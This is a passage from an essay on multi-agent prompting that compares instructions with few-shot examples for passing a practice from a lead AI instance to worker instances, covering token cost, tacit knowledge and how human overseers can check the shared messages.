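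Choosing the examples can take more tokens than using them. Trying 32 sets of eight examples on 50 practice messages takes 1,600 runs and 3.84 million tokens, eight times as many as the 200 workers will read. Such a search makes sense for a prompt that a company will use every day, but hardly for a single job. Searching for an instruction has the same problem on a smaller scale, but testing one instruction on the same messages takes only 7,500 tokens.

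### Do examples carry tacit knowledge?

People who favour examples point out that a sender can produce them without understanding its own skill, like the teachers who couldn't see the colours in the game by Sumers and colleagues. Similarly, a DSPy program learned to reason inside its answer. Its examples passed on this behaviour, although no instruction described it and the people who ran the program found it only afterwards.

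A sceptic could explain the same result by saying that GPT-3.5 could already reason step by step, and the examples only made it do so more often. On this view, few-shot experiments mostly show examples cueing skills the model already has, rather than teaching it new ones. The sceptic can also point out that the labels on eight messages sorted between two teams convey at most eight bits about the company's practice, too few to capture the feel for doubtful messages that a clerk builds up over two hundred cases. Whole replies convey more than labels do, but the worker still has to infer which of their features matter.

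The two sides disagree less once the source of the skill is clear. The sceptic is right that a cue is enough for skills from training, so a decomposition scheme loses little by splitting work that relies on them. When the sender learned a practice from its prompt, examples give the worker information it doesn't have, but only as much as the sender includes. If a program instead fetches for each worker the few of the two hundred messages most similar to its task, as one did with the Kalamang sentences, the scheme doesn't need to compress the practice, and all the messages remain available outside any single instance.

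No study has measured how much of a practice carries over when an instance that can't state it passes it to another. An experiment would have to give a current model a practice through its prompt and confirm that the model follows it but can't state it after several attempts. It would then have to compare fresh instances given eight examples, retrieved examples or the model's best description. Existing studies measure the gap between doing and stating, or compare examples with instructions, but none does both with a strong reasoning model and identical weights.

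### Which message can a person check?

In some schemes a person has to approve what one instance sends to others, because a mistake in a shared message reaches every worker. Mohtashami and colleagues see an advantage in teaching through text because anyone can read what the teachers wrote, unlike the updates that models exchange when they train together. Both instructions and examples are readable, but in different ways.

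An instruction is quicker to read than a set of examples. At four tokens to three words and 240 words a minute, a 150-token instruction takes about half a minute to read, and eight 300-token examples take seven and a half. A manager can also compare a written rule directly with the company's policy and notice a missing exception. But if the lead writes a separate 150-token brief for each of the 200 workers, the manager has 22,500 words to read, which takes more than an hour and a half, so instructions are only quicker to review if the workers share one message.

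The weakness of an instruction is that its effect may differ from its meaning. "Handle urgent complaints first" looks reasonable, but the overseer can't see what the worker will count as urgent. The worker may also follow a nearby example instead of the rule, as PaLM 2 did with its sarcasm questions.

Examples are more concrete than written instructions. Someone who knows the business can judge whether "Can I have next month free?" → Billing is right without predicting how a model will read a phrase. But checking examples one at a time misses patterns across them, such as a run of "yes" answers or a habit of apologising. A sender can choose eight messages from two hundred in about 5.5 × 10¹³ ways, and many of those choices would mislead a worker even if every label were correct. An overseer therefore has to check what was left out, which requires access to the full set.

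Bootstrapped demonstrations can also mislead people about what was checked. The introduction to Ought's *Factored Cognition* distinguishes process-based systems, in which people can follow how a task breaks down and supervise the steps, from outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the results. A DSPy program has visible steps like a process-based system, but it usually picks its demonstrations by outcome. Someone who sees a neat list of steps may assume that a person approved each one, when the metric checked only the final answer.

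An overseer can get around some of this by testing the message as well as reading it. Running twenty borderline customer messages through a fresh worker would show how it understands "urgent" or whether it has picked up the apology. The test works the same way whether the overseer passes examples or instructions, but it finds only the faults that those twenty messages expose.

None of these studies has measured whether people are better at checking instructions or examples. Researchers could test this directly by planting the same error, such as sending requests for account credit to Support, in an instruction and in a set of examples. They could then give each version to people who know the correct policy and measure how many notice the error and how long they take.
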